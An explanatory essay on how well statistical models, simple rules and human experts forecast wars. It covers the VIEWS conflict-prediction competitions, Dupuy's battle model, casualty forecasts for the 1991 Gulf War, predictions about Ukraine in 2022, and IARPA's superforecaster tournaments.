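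Academic research on the causes of civil war was of limited help to forecasters. Variables that explain past wars well can still predict future ones poorly. According to *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022), the political scientists Ward, Greenhill and Bakke showed in 2010 that decades of such studies had barely improved on the predictions of a very simple model.

### The first VIEWS competition

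By 2020, models could predict fairly well where fighting would continue. The VIEWS team wanted to know whether anyone could also forecast changes, so it invited researchers to predict how much monthly deaths in each African country or grid square would rise or fall. Fifteen teams had until 30 September 2020 to submit forecasts for October 2020 to March 2021, using data up to August. They also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019 as a larger test. The competition measured changes proportionally, so a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counted the same as one from 1,000 to 2,700.

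Looking back, Hegre and colleagues write that a rule predicting no change beat most of the entries on common measures. PRIO reports in its own summary that the models predicted changes better than a baseline. The two accounts seem to refer to different baselines. Every country-level entry beat the random forest that the organisers supplied as a benchmark. But on a measure that added up the distances between forecast and outcome, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong, every country-level entry did worse than the no-change rule, while a few of the entries for individual squares did better.

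A model can judge the risk correctly and still lose on that measure, which adds up the plain distances between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows that a peaceful country has a 30% chance of 100 deaths next month and a 70% chance of none. Forecasting the average, 30 deaths, gives an expected error of 42 (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70), while forecasting zero gives 30. The measure therefore rewards predicting peace even when the forecaster knows that the risk is high. With squared errors, the forecast of 30 does better, with an expected error of 2,100 compared with 3,000 for the forecast of zero.

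An average of all the entries in the competition was more accurate than most of them individually, though the best entries beat it. Averaging human forecasts brings a similar gain. Models that used little more than the timing and location of recent violence also did well, which suggests that much of the predictive information is in that history.

The ranking was shaky because it covered only six months of outcomes, and changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique accounted for most of the movement in the scores. One war could therefore decide whether a team won or lost. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, five weeks after the deadline, and killed more than 1,300 people in one month.

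### The 2023/24 challenge

In the next contest, funded by the German foreign ministry, teams forecast a range of possible death tolls instead of a single number. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025, and also made forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as if working at the time.

The main score extends the Brier score to quantities, and lower is better. For every possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability that the true toll will be no higher than that, squares the gap between this probability and the outcome (1 if the toll was no higher, 0 if it was), and adds up the results. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths. It scores 1 if nobody dies (0.1² × 100) and 81 if 100 people die (0.9² × 100). A flat forecast of zero scores 0 and 100. If the 10% is right, the first forecast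 has an expected score of 9 and the flat zero has an expected score of 10, so including the risk gives a better score on average.

The organisers also scored several simple rules. "Conflictology" treats each of a country's monthly death tolls from the past 12 months as equally likely for every month of the coming year. The name is a play on climatology, because weather forecasters have long used past weather in the same way. Another rule assumes that the latest known monthly toll will continue, and another always forecasts zero.

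Randahl and Vegelius (2024), in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, list the country-level scores for 2018 to 2023. These are some of them, with lower scores better:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| ShapeFinder, which finds past sequences of deaths that resemble the latest one and averages what followed | 44.9 |
| Randahl and Vegelius's own model | 45.9 |
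| ConflictForecast, which uses conflict history and the topics of six million news articles | 47.5 |
| Conflictology | 49.4 |
| Always zero | 56.8 |
| Latest monthly toll continues | 158.2 |

Randahl and Vegelius put each country in one of four states: peace, escalation (deaths this month but not last month), war, and de-escalation. A random forest estimates the chance of moving from one state to another. Their model then simulates many possible paths through the coming year and draws a death toll for each month.

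Only six of the 16 entries beat Conflictology on this score, and the best beat it by 9%. The worst entries scored in the millions, which is possible only if a model forecasts absurdly high death tolls. Forecasting that the latest month's death toll would continue did far worse than forecasting no deaths anywhere, because one exceptionally bloody month then became the forecast for a whole year. A good "no change" rule for death tolls therefore has to use the range of tolls from recent months.

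The live forecasts were a harder test, since nobody could fit a model to the outcomes in advance. In a report on the standings as of February 2025, PRIO ranked Conflictology first for both countries and squares. Randahl and Vegelius's model was close behind in the country forecasts. Next came a model from Patrick Brandt's team, which had scored 132 on the 2018 to 2023 test, more than twice as bad as always forecasting zero. Such a large rise in the rankings suggests that a model's results on one set of wars are a poor guide to its results on the next.

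Mittermaier and colleagues report that their models finished first among the teams' entries for individual squares. That ranking covers only the entries, so it doesn't show whether the models matched Conflictology. They had beaten it on the earlier years, though the margins look small. In 2023, for example, their main model scored 0.215 and the rule that always forecasts zero scored 0.224.

A rule with no fitted weights beat most of the specialists, but this is weaker evidence for simple rules than it appears, because the main score mostly measures accuracy on the biggest wars. A forecast that misses a new conflict that kills 100 people in a month loses 100 points, while one that predicts 5,500 deaths in Ukraine when the toll is 5,000 loses 500. Mittermaier and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99998 between their yearly scores and the number of people killed.

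Another of the contest's measures depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the correct range of deaths, such as 11 to 25, so large wars dominate it less. On that measure, Randahl and Vegelius had the best country-level score for 2018 to 2023, at 0.58, compared with 0.65 for Conflictology and 1.59 for always forecasting zero. Their entry and ConflictForecast were the only ones that beat all four of the organisers' simple rules on all three measures. The fitted models seem to contain a little information beyond what is in a country's last 12 months of data.

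### Why new wars are harder to forecast than continuing ones

Conflictology is a poor warning system because it gives a country that has been at peace for 12 months no chance of war in the next 12. The rule could still lead the contest, which shows how much of conflict forecasting consists of predicting that wars will continue.

A war leaves behind armed groups, grievances and weapons, so it tends to continue or restart in the same place. A model can account for all of these through the number of recent deaths, without measuring each one. But recent deaths are zero in every peaceful country, so there the model must rely on other predictors, such as poverty and political institutions. These barely change from month to month, so they can distinguish Chad's risk from Norway's but can't show when a war in Chad will start.

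Mittermaier and colleagues found their models better at predicting where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the 1,000 forecast tolls were zero, but a significant number of people died. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which describes the rival ShapeFinder model, includes a VIEWS forecast for the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023 that looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares and ShapeFinder in each of 8, while 7 squares actually had that many. An example chosen by a rival is weak evidence about VIEWS in general, but this kind of blurring is what one would expect from a model that leans on recent violence.

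Onsets are also too few for a model to learn from. Mittermaier and colleagues had more than four million rows of data on their squares when they set up their models, and fewer than 0.4% of the rows had any deaths. Only a fraction of those were examples of violence starting in a quiet place. With so few examples, a model has little chance of finding the combinations of conditions that precede onsets, and some of the patterns it does find may no longer hold.

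The records have gaps as well. Reporters cannot reach every battlefield, and newspapers cover some wars less than others. Governments sometimes misreport economic figures, and much of the data arrives months late. The most important missing fact is often what the people involved intend. A general may decide to shoot in one country but not in another with the same poverty, excluded minority and protests.

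A model can have high overall accuracy without predicting new wars, because a forecast of no change is right about nearly every country in any given month. Its score on peaceful countries alone is a better test of whether it can warn of new wars.

VIEWS's developers have worked for years to forecast onsets better, and Hegre (2020) presents a revision of the system meant to do so. The original version had some success with young conflicts. In October 2018 it flagged Southern Cameroon and northern Mozambique, where fighting had begun in 2017 and continued for years. These forecasts correctly predicted that the violence would persist and spread, but they did not predict its outbreak.

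### VIEWS's forecast for 2026

In December 2025 PRIO (2025) published VIEWS's projections of deaths in state-based conflicts in 2026. Ukraine came first with 28,300, followed by Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso. Here are the top three beside the deaths that the Uppsala programme had recorded from January to October 2025:

| Conflict | Deaths, January to October 2025 | Per month | Projection for 2026 | Per month |
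|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 5,960 | 28,300 | 2,360 |
| Palestine/Israel | about 14,000 | 1,400 | 7,700 | 640 |
| Sudan | about 7,200 | 720 | 4,300 | 360 |

In all three conflicts, the projected monthly death toll was at most half the 2025 rate. If the fighting in Ukraine had continued at its 2025 rate, deaths there would have passed the full-year projection in less than five months.

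The Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 was a good reason to forecast fewer deaths in Palestine and Israel. A lower total was also plausible because 2025 was exceptional, and extreme years tend to be followed by less extreme ones. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) reports about 244,600 deaths that year in conflict of all kinds, the most since 1994. The forecast of 28,300 deaths in Ukraine is harder to justify. PRIO describes the numbers as averages that allow for the possibility that the war will end, but 28,300 implies roughly a 40% chance of another year at the 2025 rate and a 60% chance of immediate peace. Few observers in December 2025 would have put the chance of immediate peace so high. PRIO itself says that VIEWS's forecasts tend to be too low.

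The Uppsala programme can't compile its final count for 2026 until the year ends, but the forecast's weak points are already clear. VIEWS's average will be less accurate than a rule that repeats last year's toll if a war continues at full strength, and more accurate if the war stops in the spring.

Sudan's projection more than doubled in a month, which Hegre, who leads the VIEWS team, called a "clear warning bell". But the war was already more than two years old, and the new figure was still below the toll Sudan had suffered in the first ten months of 2025. The model's projections appear to have followed events there more than they anticipated them.

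Iran was not on the VIEWS list of the ten deadliest conflicts. Such a list is bound to consist mostly of countries already at war. Whether anyone would attack Iran depended on decisions by a few governments, which the predictors in VIEWS don't measure.

As evidence of a strong record, PRIO says that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023, but it gives no baseline. The obvious baseline is the previous year's ten deadliest countries, which would probably have been a good forecast too, since big wars rarely end within a year.

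These questions matter because officials use the forecasts. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the system's funders, says that the British, German and Canadian governments use them in internal planning, though PRIO rarely learns how. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with VIEWS on a scheme that would use conflict forecasts to release money before a food crisis. Because the forecasts systematically underestimate deaths, a threshold set in numbers of deaths would release the money too late.

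### Models against people

Researchers have very rarely compared models like these directly with human forecasters. The two VIEWS competitions compared models only with other models and simple rules, so the results can't show whether a specialist on the Sahel would have forecast violence in Mali better than the models did.

The Early Warning Project, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum runs to warn of mass atrocities, came closer than most to allowing a comparison between a model and experts. It ranked countries statistically by their risk of a new mass killing and set up a pool of experts who gave probabilities and could revise them as news came in. But the ranking covered nearly every country once a year, while the experts answered questions about selected countries, and the project used the two as complements. Even if both had forecast the same events, it would take a long time to tell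 which was more accurate, because a new mass killing begins in only one or two countries in a typical year. A decade would provide perhaps 15 events for the comparison.

Tetlock's tournament had thousands of human forecasters but, for most questions, no model to compare them with. ForecastBench includes questions about conflict data, but it compares people with language models, not with systems such as VIEWS.

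Part of the difficulty is the number of forecasts. VIEWS divides Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares, so a year of monthly forecasts comes to more than 157,000, which no panel of experts could produce. People also watch some countries much more closely than others, while the VIEWS team deliberately gives every place the same coverage, however little it matters to the great powers. In quiet regions that no analyst follows, there are no expert forecasts to compare with the model's.

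Analysts might do better than models in a case like Tigray. In September 2020, before the competition's deadline, the region held an election that Ethiopia's federal government had declared illegal. An analyst of Ethiopia would have known this and understood what it meant. The entries relied mainly on counts of past deaths and slow-moving national statistics, and their data stopped in August. The election looks like a broken-leg cue, a fact missing from a model that should change its forecast. But it is easy to single out in hindsight, and defiant regional governments are more common than civil wars. To test whether analysts would have beaten the models, we would need the probabilities they gave that September for every country in Africa, including those where tensions did not lead to war.

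## Forecasts of battles, casualties and the length of wars

A government that expects a war wants to know who will win, how many of its soldiers will die and how long the fighting will last. Military analysts use combat models, which calculate the result of a battle from the size, weapons and situation of the two armies. A system like VIEWS is little help here because it relies on recent violence in the same place, and there may be none before a war.

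### Dupuy's formula

One of the best-known battle models is the Quantified Judgment Model, built by Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian. He based it on records of past battles and on Carl von Clausewitz's argument that numbers alone would decide a battle between equally good troops in equal circumstances. *Combat Power vs Combat Power* (Lawrence, 2017) gives the formula as P = S × V × CEV, where P is combat power, and the side with more combat power should win.

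- S is the strength of the force. Desmond (2007), in *Implementation of the Quantified Judgment Model*, starts with each weapon's rate of fire, multiplies it by factors such as accuracy, range and the number of people one hit can harm, and allows for how widely modern soldiers spread out. In a study of the 1940 Flanders campaign, Dupuy counted a tank as 50 infantrymen and an aircraft as 100.
- V covers the circumstances, including terrain, weather, surprise, air superiority and posture. Dupuy's posture factor is 1.0 for attackers, 1.3 for troops in a hasty defence, 1.5 for a prepared defence and 1.6 for a fortified one.
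- CEV, the combat effectiveness value, stands for the quality of the troops, meaning their leadership, training, morale and experience.

Suppose an attacker has a strength of 60,000 and a defender in prepared positions has 30,000. The defender's power is 30,000 × 1.5, or 45,000, so the attacker leads by 1.33 to 1 and the model predicts that the attack will succeed. If the armies, weapons and ground stay the same but the defending troops are 1.4 times as effective as the attackers, the defender's power rises to 63,000, the ratio falls to 0.95, and the model predicts that the attack will fail.

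### Where the quality factor comes from

Dupuy calculated troop quality from the results of past battles. He scored each side's performance, divided one score by the other, and compared the result with the ratio of combat power that the formula gave without quality. If two sides had equal power before quality was included and one scored 8 and the other 6, the first side's troops must have been 1.33 times as effective.

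The score adds together points for ground gained or held, casualties, and how far the force accomplished its mission. A judge rates the last from 1 to 10, and 5, 6 and 7 are all acceptable marks for a substantial but incomplete success. If the side with 8 points got 6 of them for its mission, a stricter judge could have given it 5 and a more lenient one 7. Its troops would then have been between 1.17 and 1.5 times as effective, even if the judges agreed on everything that happened. The Dupuy Institute, which carries on his work, calls the mission score "fuzzy" and concedes there is no systematic way to assign it.

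The quality factor also includes the effects of anything the rest of the formula doesn't account for, such as luck, a bad plan or a miscounted regiment. With that factor included, the model is bound to fit the battle the factor was calculated from. An analyst forecasting a new battle has to estimate quality in advance, and unless the same armies have fought recently, the estimate is an expert's opinion expressed as a number. Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model similarly depended on expert ratings.

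Tests of the model are of limited use to forecasters. In *The Value of Field Fortifications in Modern Warfare*, Dupuy, Hayes and colleagues (1979) used the model to replay 14 battles from the Second World War and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, adjusted its constants, and compared the adjusted results with the same battles. This breaks Meehl's rule that a formula must be tested on an independent sample. The Dupuy Institute reports that its director, Lawrence, counts six or seven validation tests. Even a good result on past battles depends on troop numbers that historians have had time to check, which forecasters would not have.

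The Pentagon's own models rested on so little evidence about real combat that in 1991 the RAND analysts Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal called the problem a "base of sand". *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* found that the usual methods of estimating casualties, including simulations, missed important patterns in armies' actual losses.

### The casualty forecasts of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition began its air attack in January 1991. In the five months between, officials and independent analysts put forecasts on record. The table gives their forecasts of American casualties, as reported in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* (2016), and in The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

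| Forecaster | Killed | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to the press | – | 20,000–30,000 |
| Army Personnel Command, early estimate | – | about 40,000 |
| Central Command medical staff | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Barry Posen, from casualty rates in earlier wars | from 1,000 | 4,000–10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, from his own combat model | 1,049–4,136 | 3,344–16,059 |
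| Dupuy, all plans with a ground attack | 564–2,068 | 1,451–16,645 |
| John Mearsheimer, from a comparison of the two armies | under 1,000 | – |
| Actual | 148 | 615 |

All the forecast totals were too high. The lowest official figure was more than 30 times the real total, Epstein's best case was more than five times the real total, and the bottom of Dupuy's range was more than twice the real total. Dupuy had said his figures would probably be accurate to within 50%. His separate forecast for an air campaign with no ground attack, 380 to 630 casualties, included the real total, but the coalition also attacked on the ground.

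Some of the official numbers were worst cases rather than best guesses. *U.S. Was Ready for 20,000 Casualties--Schwarzkopf* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reports that Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, told senators that 20,000 was a "worst-case estimate" and that he had 18,000 hospital beds ready. Planners should prepare for more wounded than the most likely number, because people die when beds run short, while spare beds only waste money. That doesn't excuse all of the overestimate. Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* traces the army planners' figures, up to 20,000 casualties in five days and a war of six months, to the AirLand Battle doctrine of the time.

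Other forecasts were really attempts to influence policy. The strategist Edward Luttwak had told the Senate that thousands of Americans would die in a ground invasion. Once the war was nearly over, he told The Seattle Times that he had been pushing for reliance on air power and had never intended to give his real forecast. Nobody was scoring forecasts for accuracy, which would have given him a poor rating for this one.

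Dupuy's errors are the easiest to trace, because he published his inputs. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016) compares them with later figures. He assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against 435,000 for the coalition. A US Air Force survey in 1993 found only 336,000 Iraqis in and near Kuwait in January 1991, and desertion and bombing had cut them to between 200,000 and 220,000 when the ground attack began. The coalition had about 540,000. So Dupuy assumed a slight Iraqi advantage in numbers, when the coalition outnumbered the Iraqis by about 2.6 to 1. Even troop numbers, which are supposed to be the easy input, were hard to get right. After the war, Schwarzkopf still said there had been 623,000 Iraqis in the area.

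Dupuy also admitted that he had underestimated the effects of the bombing and how much better the coalition's troops were. When he reran the model for the ground war with new assumptions, it gave 70 Americans killed and 417 wounded. The Los Angeles Times (1991) put the actual ground-war deaths at 79. The close match doesn't vindicate the formula, because Dupuy already knew the result when he chose the new assumptions and could adjust the quality factor to fit it. He also didn't publish the details.

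Epstein likewise blamed his inputs. The Iraqis hadn't resisted, he said, and "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." This is a poor defence, because whether the enemy would fight was the most important thing to forecast. A model that assumes resistance can only estimate how bad a war would be if the enemy resists. Dupuy's formula at least includes morale, though it offers no way to measure it beforehand.

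Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, made the best forecast, and he did so without a formula. Two days before the bombing started, he wrote that the coalition would win in a week or less. The ground war took four days, whereas Posen had expected about 20 and Epstein 15 to 21. Mearsheimer judged the quality gap better than the modellers did, but his casualty forecast was less impressive than its reputation. He predicted "fewer than 1,000" killed, which is only an upper limit, and that limit was just 49 below the bottom of Epstein's range. He also expected armoured breakthroughs to keep losses down, and like everyone else he failed to foresee the 38 days of bombing. The political scientist John Mueller points out in *The Perfect Enemy* that several well-known accounts of the victory hardly mention how low Iraqi morale was.

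Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam*, written shortly before the 2003 Iraq war, defends the independent analysts who made forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War. Their casualty estimates were generally more accurate than the Pentagon's, and nearly all of them correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam. That prediction was more useful to a president deciding whether to fight than the specific casualty figures.

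### How long the 2003 war would last

Models of how long wars last are closer to Meehl's formulas, because researchers fit them to past cases. In 1996 the political scientists Scott Bennett and Allan Stam published a model for wars between states, with inputs that include terrain, the balance of forces and each side's strategy.

A model of war length can estimate the chance that a war will end in any given month. If that chance is a constant 5%, the average war lasts 20 months, but half of such wars end within 14 months and one in ten lasts more than 45. Even a perfect model would give a very wide range for a single war, and almost any length would be consistent with it.

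Bennett and Stam later applied their approach to the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Strategy was the difficult input because the forecast depended on how the Iraqis would choose to fight. A conventional defence by an outmatched army tends to collapse quickly, while a guerrilla campaign can go on for years.

Whether a forecast of the Iraq War's length was right also depended on what counts as the end. President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat operations on 1 May 2003, six weeks after the invasion, but American troops fought insurgents for years afterwards and left in December 2011. Forecasts of two months and eight years could therefore both be considered about right, the first for the war between two states and the second for the war that followed. The model's data consisted of wars between states, which suggests using the first date, but a government deciding whether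 to invade would have cared about the second. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity only by specifying, before a war starts, which event will count as its end.

In *Revisiting predictions of war duration* (2009), Bennett and Stam corrected errors in the accuracy they had reported for the 1996 model. The corrected model still had significantly smaller errors than a naive one, which is the right comparison, but the reporting errors had gone uncorrected for years.

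After the Iraqi insurgency had lasted more than a year, The Dupuy Institute estimated its future course from a different set of past cases. The institute's *Forecasting the Iraqi Insurgency* (2019) lists the criteria for the 28 it chose. Each was a conflict since 1945 in which a developed country had sent troops to support or set up a government in a developing one and had fought local guerrillas for more than a year. The last criterion is sensible, because insurgencies that end early have little bearing on one that has already lasted that long. But this reference class was much easier to choose in 2004 than in March 2003, when nobody knew that there would be an insurgency of that length.

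### Ukraine in February 2022

Western intelligence agencies foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but prominent forecasts of the fighting were wrong. Cohen and O’Brien (2024) recall in *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* that prominent analysts, many of them specialists on the Russian military, confidently predicted a Russian victory within weeks. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops had withdrawn from around the city by early April 2022, and the war was continuing at the end of 2025.

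Cohen and O'Brien's CSIS report, *The Russia-Ukraine War*, argues that analysts badly misjudged both armies' abilities and were far too certain of their judgments. Others put more weight on how Russia used its army. *Start with the Political* (War on the Rocks, 2022) begins with Moscow's mistaken political assumptions and warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. A 2022 article from CNAS, a Washington think tank, points to falsified reports inside the Russian army and an initial plan that ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander.

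If the plan was to blame, the analysts may have judged roughly correctly what the Russian army could do but misjudged what it would try. But Russia dropped the plan that spring and still had not won almost four years later. Western weapons are part of the reason, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests a better plan would not have been enough for the quick victory analysts expected.

The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) replies to Cohen and O'Brien that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a fair excuse for getting a forecast wrong, but it does not justify having been confident in it.

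Nobody appears to have published a calculation of whether a force-ratio model would have done better, and the answer depends on how many factors the model includes. American officials estimated that Russia had up to 190,000 troops near Ukraine, which had about 200,000 soldiers on active duty. Anyone comparing only headcounts would have expected the attack to struggle, and would have been more accurate than most of the experts.

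Dupuy's formula counts weapons, and Russia had far more aircraft, missiles and artillery. If these gave Russia three times Ukraine's strength, and prepared positions multiplied Ukraine's strength by 1.5, Russia would still lead by 2 to 1. The model would then predict a Ukrainian success only if Ukrainian troops were rated more than twice as effective as Russian troops. Analysts who thought that Russia had modernised its army would be unlikely to have entered such a number, so the model would probably also have overestimated Russia.

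### The three-to-one rule

Armies have long used the simpler rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. Military History Online's *Mastering the Correlation of Forces* cites a 2024 US Army manual that still gives 3 to 1 as the planning ratio for attacking a prepared defence.

The rule has some basis in theory. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations in which each side's losses per hour depend on how many enemies are shooting and how effective each one is. When soldiers aim at individual targets, an army's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an attacker with three times as many soldiers is evenly matched only if each defender is nine times as effective as each attacker. When both sides fire blindly into an area, strength grows in direct proportion to numbers, and each defender has to be only three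 times as effective. Dupuy's posture factors go no higher than 1.6, well below both figures.

The meaning of the 3-to-1 rule is disputed, and the Dupuy Institute found three versions of it for casualties. An attacker who outnumbers the defender 3 to 1 supposedly loses three times as many soldiers as the defender, the same number, or a third as many, depending on the version.

Mearsheimer and Epstein argued about the 3-1 rule in the journal *International Security* in the 1980s, when both were assessing whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack in Europe. Mearsheimer relied on the rule and Epstein cited Dupuy's battle data against it, according to The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016). Mearsheimer questioned the data, and Dupuy replied in an article. About two years later, Mearsheimer made the best forecast of the Gulf War without using the rule, and Epstein did worse with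 a more elaborate model.

The Dupuy Institute has since published how often attackers won at different odds in a collection of 651 engagements:

| Attackers per defender | Engagements | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 9 | 22% |
| 0.50–0.99 | 77 | 42% |
| 1.00–1.49 | 150 | 55% |
| 1.50–1.99 | 123 | 59% |
| 2.00–2.49 | 56 | 71% |
| 2.50–2.99 | 53 | 83% |
| 3.00–3.49 | 48 | 69% |
| 3.50–3.98 | 30 | 77% |
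| 4.06–5.87 | 66 | 65% |
| 6.06–7.90 | 17 | 88% |
| 8.20–17.87 | 22 | 100% |

The three-to-one rule forecasts badly on these figures. Predicting that attackers win at 3 to 1 or better and fail otherwise would have been right about 51% of the time, while always predicting an attacker's victory would have been right 63% of the time. Lowering the threshold to even numbers raises accuracy to 66%, only three points above always picking the attacker. The attacker's win rate does rise with the force ratio, from 22% to 100%, so a forecaster would do better to convert the ratio into a probability than to use any cut-off.

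These figures probably understate how much numerical superiority matters, because commanders choose when to attack. Generals who attack with equal numbers usually have some other reason for confidence, such as surprise or better troops, and those who gather five times the enemy's numbers often do so because the enemy's position is strong. That may be why attackers won less often at 4 or 5 to 1 than at 2.5 to 1. For the same reason, the table can't be used to predict what would happen if a commander ignored the odds.

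The data have errors too. The Dupuy Institute has accepted corrections from the historian Niklas Zetterling to its records of German artillery in the Italian campaign. The force ratio also depends on the area measured, because an army with equal numbers overall can still gather three times as many troops as its enemy at one point. The ratio entered into a model for all of Ukraine can therefore differ from the ratio for the road to Kyiv.

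The Dupuy Institute also lists 15 later engagements, some from 1991. Four of the attacks failed, all of them by Iraqis, including one at odds better than 3 to 1. The attacker's identity predicted failure better than the odds did, although 15 cases are too few to establish a rule.

The 3 to 1 rule gave the correct forecast for Kyiv if the forecaster counted soldiers across the whole country. It failed for Kuwait, where the coalition won in four days with less than a 3 to 1 advantage, even by the later count.

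### Inputs, methods and a few wars

These wars are too few to show whether models or experts forecast better. The 1991 forecasters relied on similar public reports about the Iraqi army, so they tended to make similar errors, and the seven forecasts in the table are closer to one test than seven. With so many forecasts on record, at least one was also likely to come close by chance.

A single war can still be strong evidence against a confident forecast. If one analyst had given Ukraine a 5% chance of surviving the first months and another 40%, its survival would have been eight times as likely under the second forecast. Dupuy's claim to be within 50% also looks weak after one war, because the true total fell outside his range for every plan with a ground attack.

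Dupuy's miscount of Iraqi troops was an input error that he could hardly have avoided with public sources. His error about the length of the air campaign was also partly an input error, since the length depended on a plan he did not know. His error about the troops' effectiveness is harder to classify, because effectiveness is an input to the formula but the method provides no reliable way to estimate it before a war. The same mistake can therefore recur with every new opponent. Forecasters overrated the Iraqi army in 1991 and the Russian army in 2022.

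Modellers made a clearer mistake when they assumed a single value for troop quality and reported a narrow range around the result. In the example with 60,000 attackers, the defence holds if its troops are more than 1.33 times as effective. An analyst who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of that should forecast a 25% chance that the attack will fail, whatever their best guess about quality. The forecast still depends on the analyst's opinion of the troops, but the analyst has to state how sure they are, and the forecast can be scored afterwards.

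## Trials that combined human forecasters with models

A handful of wars is too few to show which forecasting method works best. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, avoided this problem by asking hundreds of smaller questions whose answers were known within months. From 2011 to 2015 it ran tournaments between five university groups, mainly to learn how to get better forecasts from people. A second programme then tested whether adding statistical models would help.

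### Selection, training, teams and pooling

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament every year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers gave probabilities on 199 questions, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to get training or not, and to work alone or in teams that shared news and argued on a website.

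The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to look for reference classes, to average estimates when they had several, and to guard against overconfidence. After the first year the project took its 60 best performers, the top 2%, and put them together in five teams. These were the first superforecasters. The table gives average scores in the second year on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale:

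| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Midway through the period when a question was open, training lowered the error scores of people working alone by 8%, and teamwork lowered those of untrained people by 18%. Mellers and colleagues found that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each year of the tournament, a large gain for 45 minutes of training.

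The superforecasters' scores were 32% lower than those of the trained teams, but this part was not an experiment. All 60 were put in elite teams, so we don't know how they would have done in ordinary ones. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams, and forecasts get worse if nobody updates them as news comes in. Still, luck can't explain their results. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If luck had put them in the top 2%, only about 2% would have stayed there.

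Finding such people takes thousands of forecasters answering hundreds of questions over several years, according to *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022).

The project then used a formula to pool everyone's forecasts. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that worked best. It converts each probability to odds, takes the geometric mean, and then extremizes the result by raising it to a power that the researchers estimate from past questions. If three people say 60%, 70% and 80%, their odds are 1.5, 2.33 and 4, and the cube root of the product is 2.41, or 71%. Extremizing with a power of 2 raises the odds to 5.8 and the forecast to 85%.

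This method beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. Pooling accounted for only part of that gain, because the project's forecasters also differed from the control group in training, teamwork and selection. In one sense the project was already a hybrid, since people supplied the probabilities and a fixed rule combined them.

None of this protected the forecasters against a surprise. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the base rate for a period that long, and reasonably lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31, where lower is better. These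 are roughly the scores for steady forecasts of 15% and 19%. The trained teams' worse score is hardly evidence that they judged the risk less well.

### The comparison with intelligence analysts

Superforecasters owe some of their reputation to a claim that they beat professional analysts. In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secrets. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, have since explained that nobody has the data to support this claim.

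Some versions of the claim are based on a study by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and his colleagues. They used a prediction market inside the intelligence services, where analysts with security clearance traded on many of the tournament's questions. On 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than that market. But the method pooled ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and the study had no pool of superforecasters alone.

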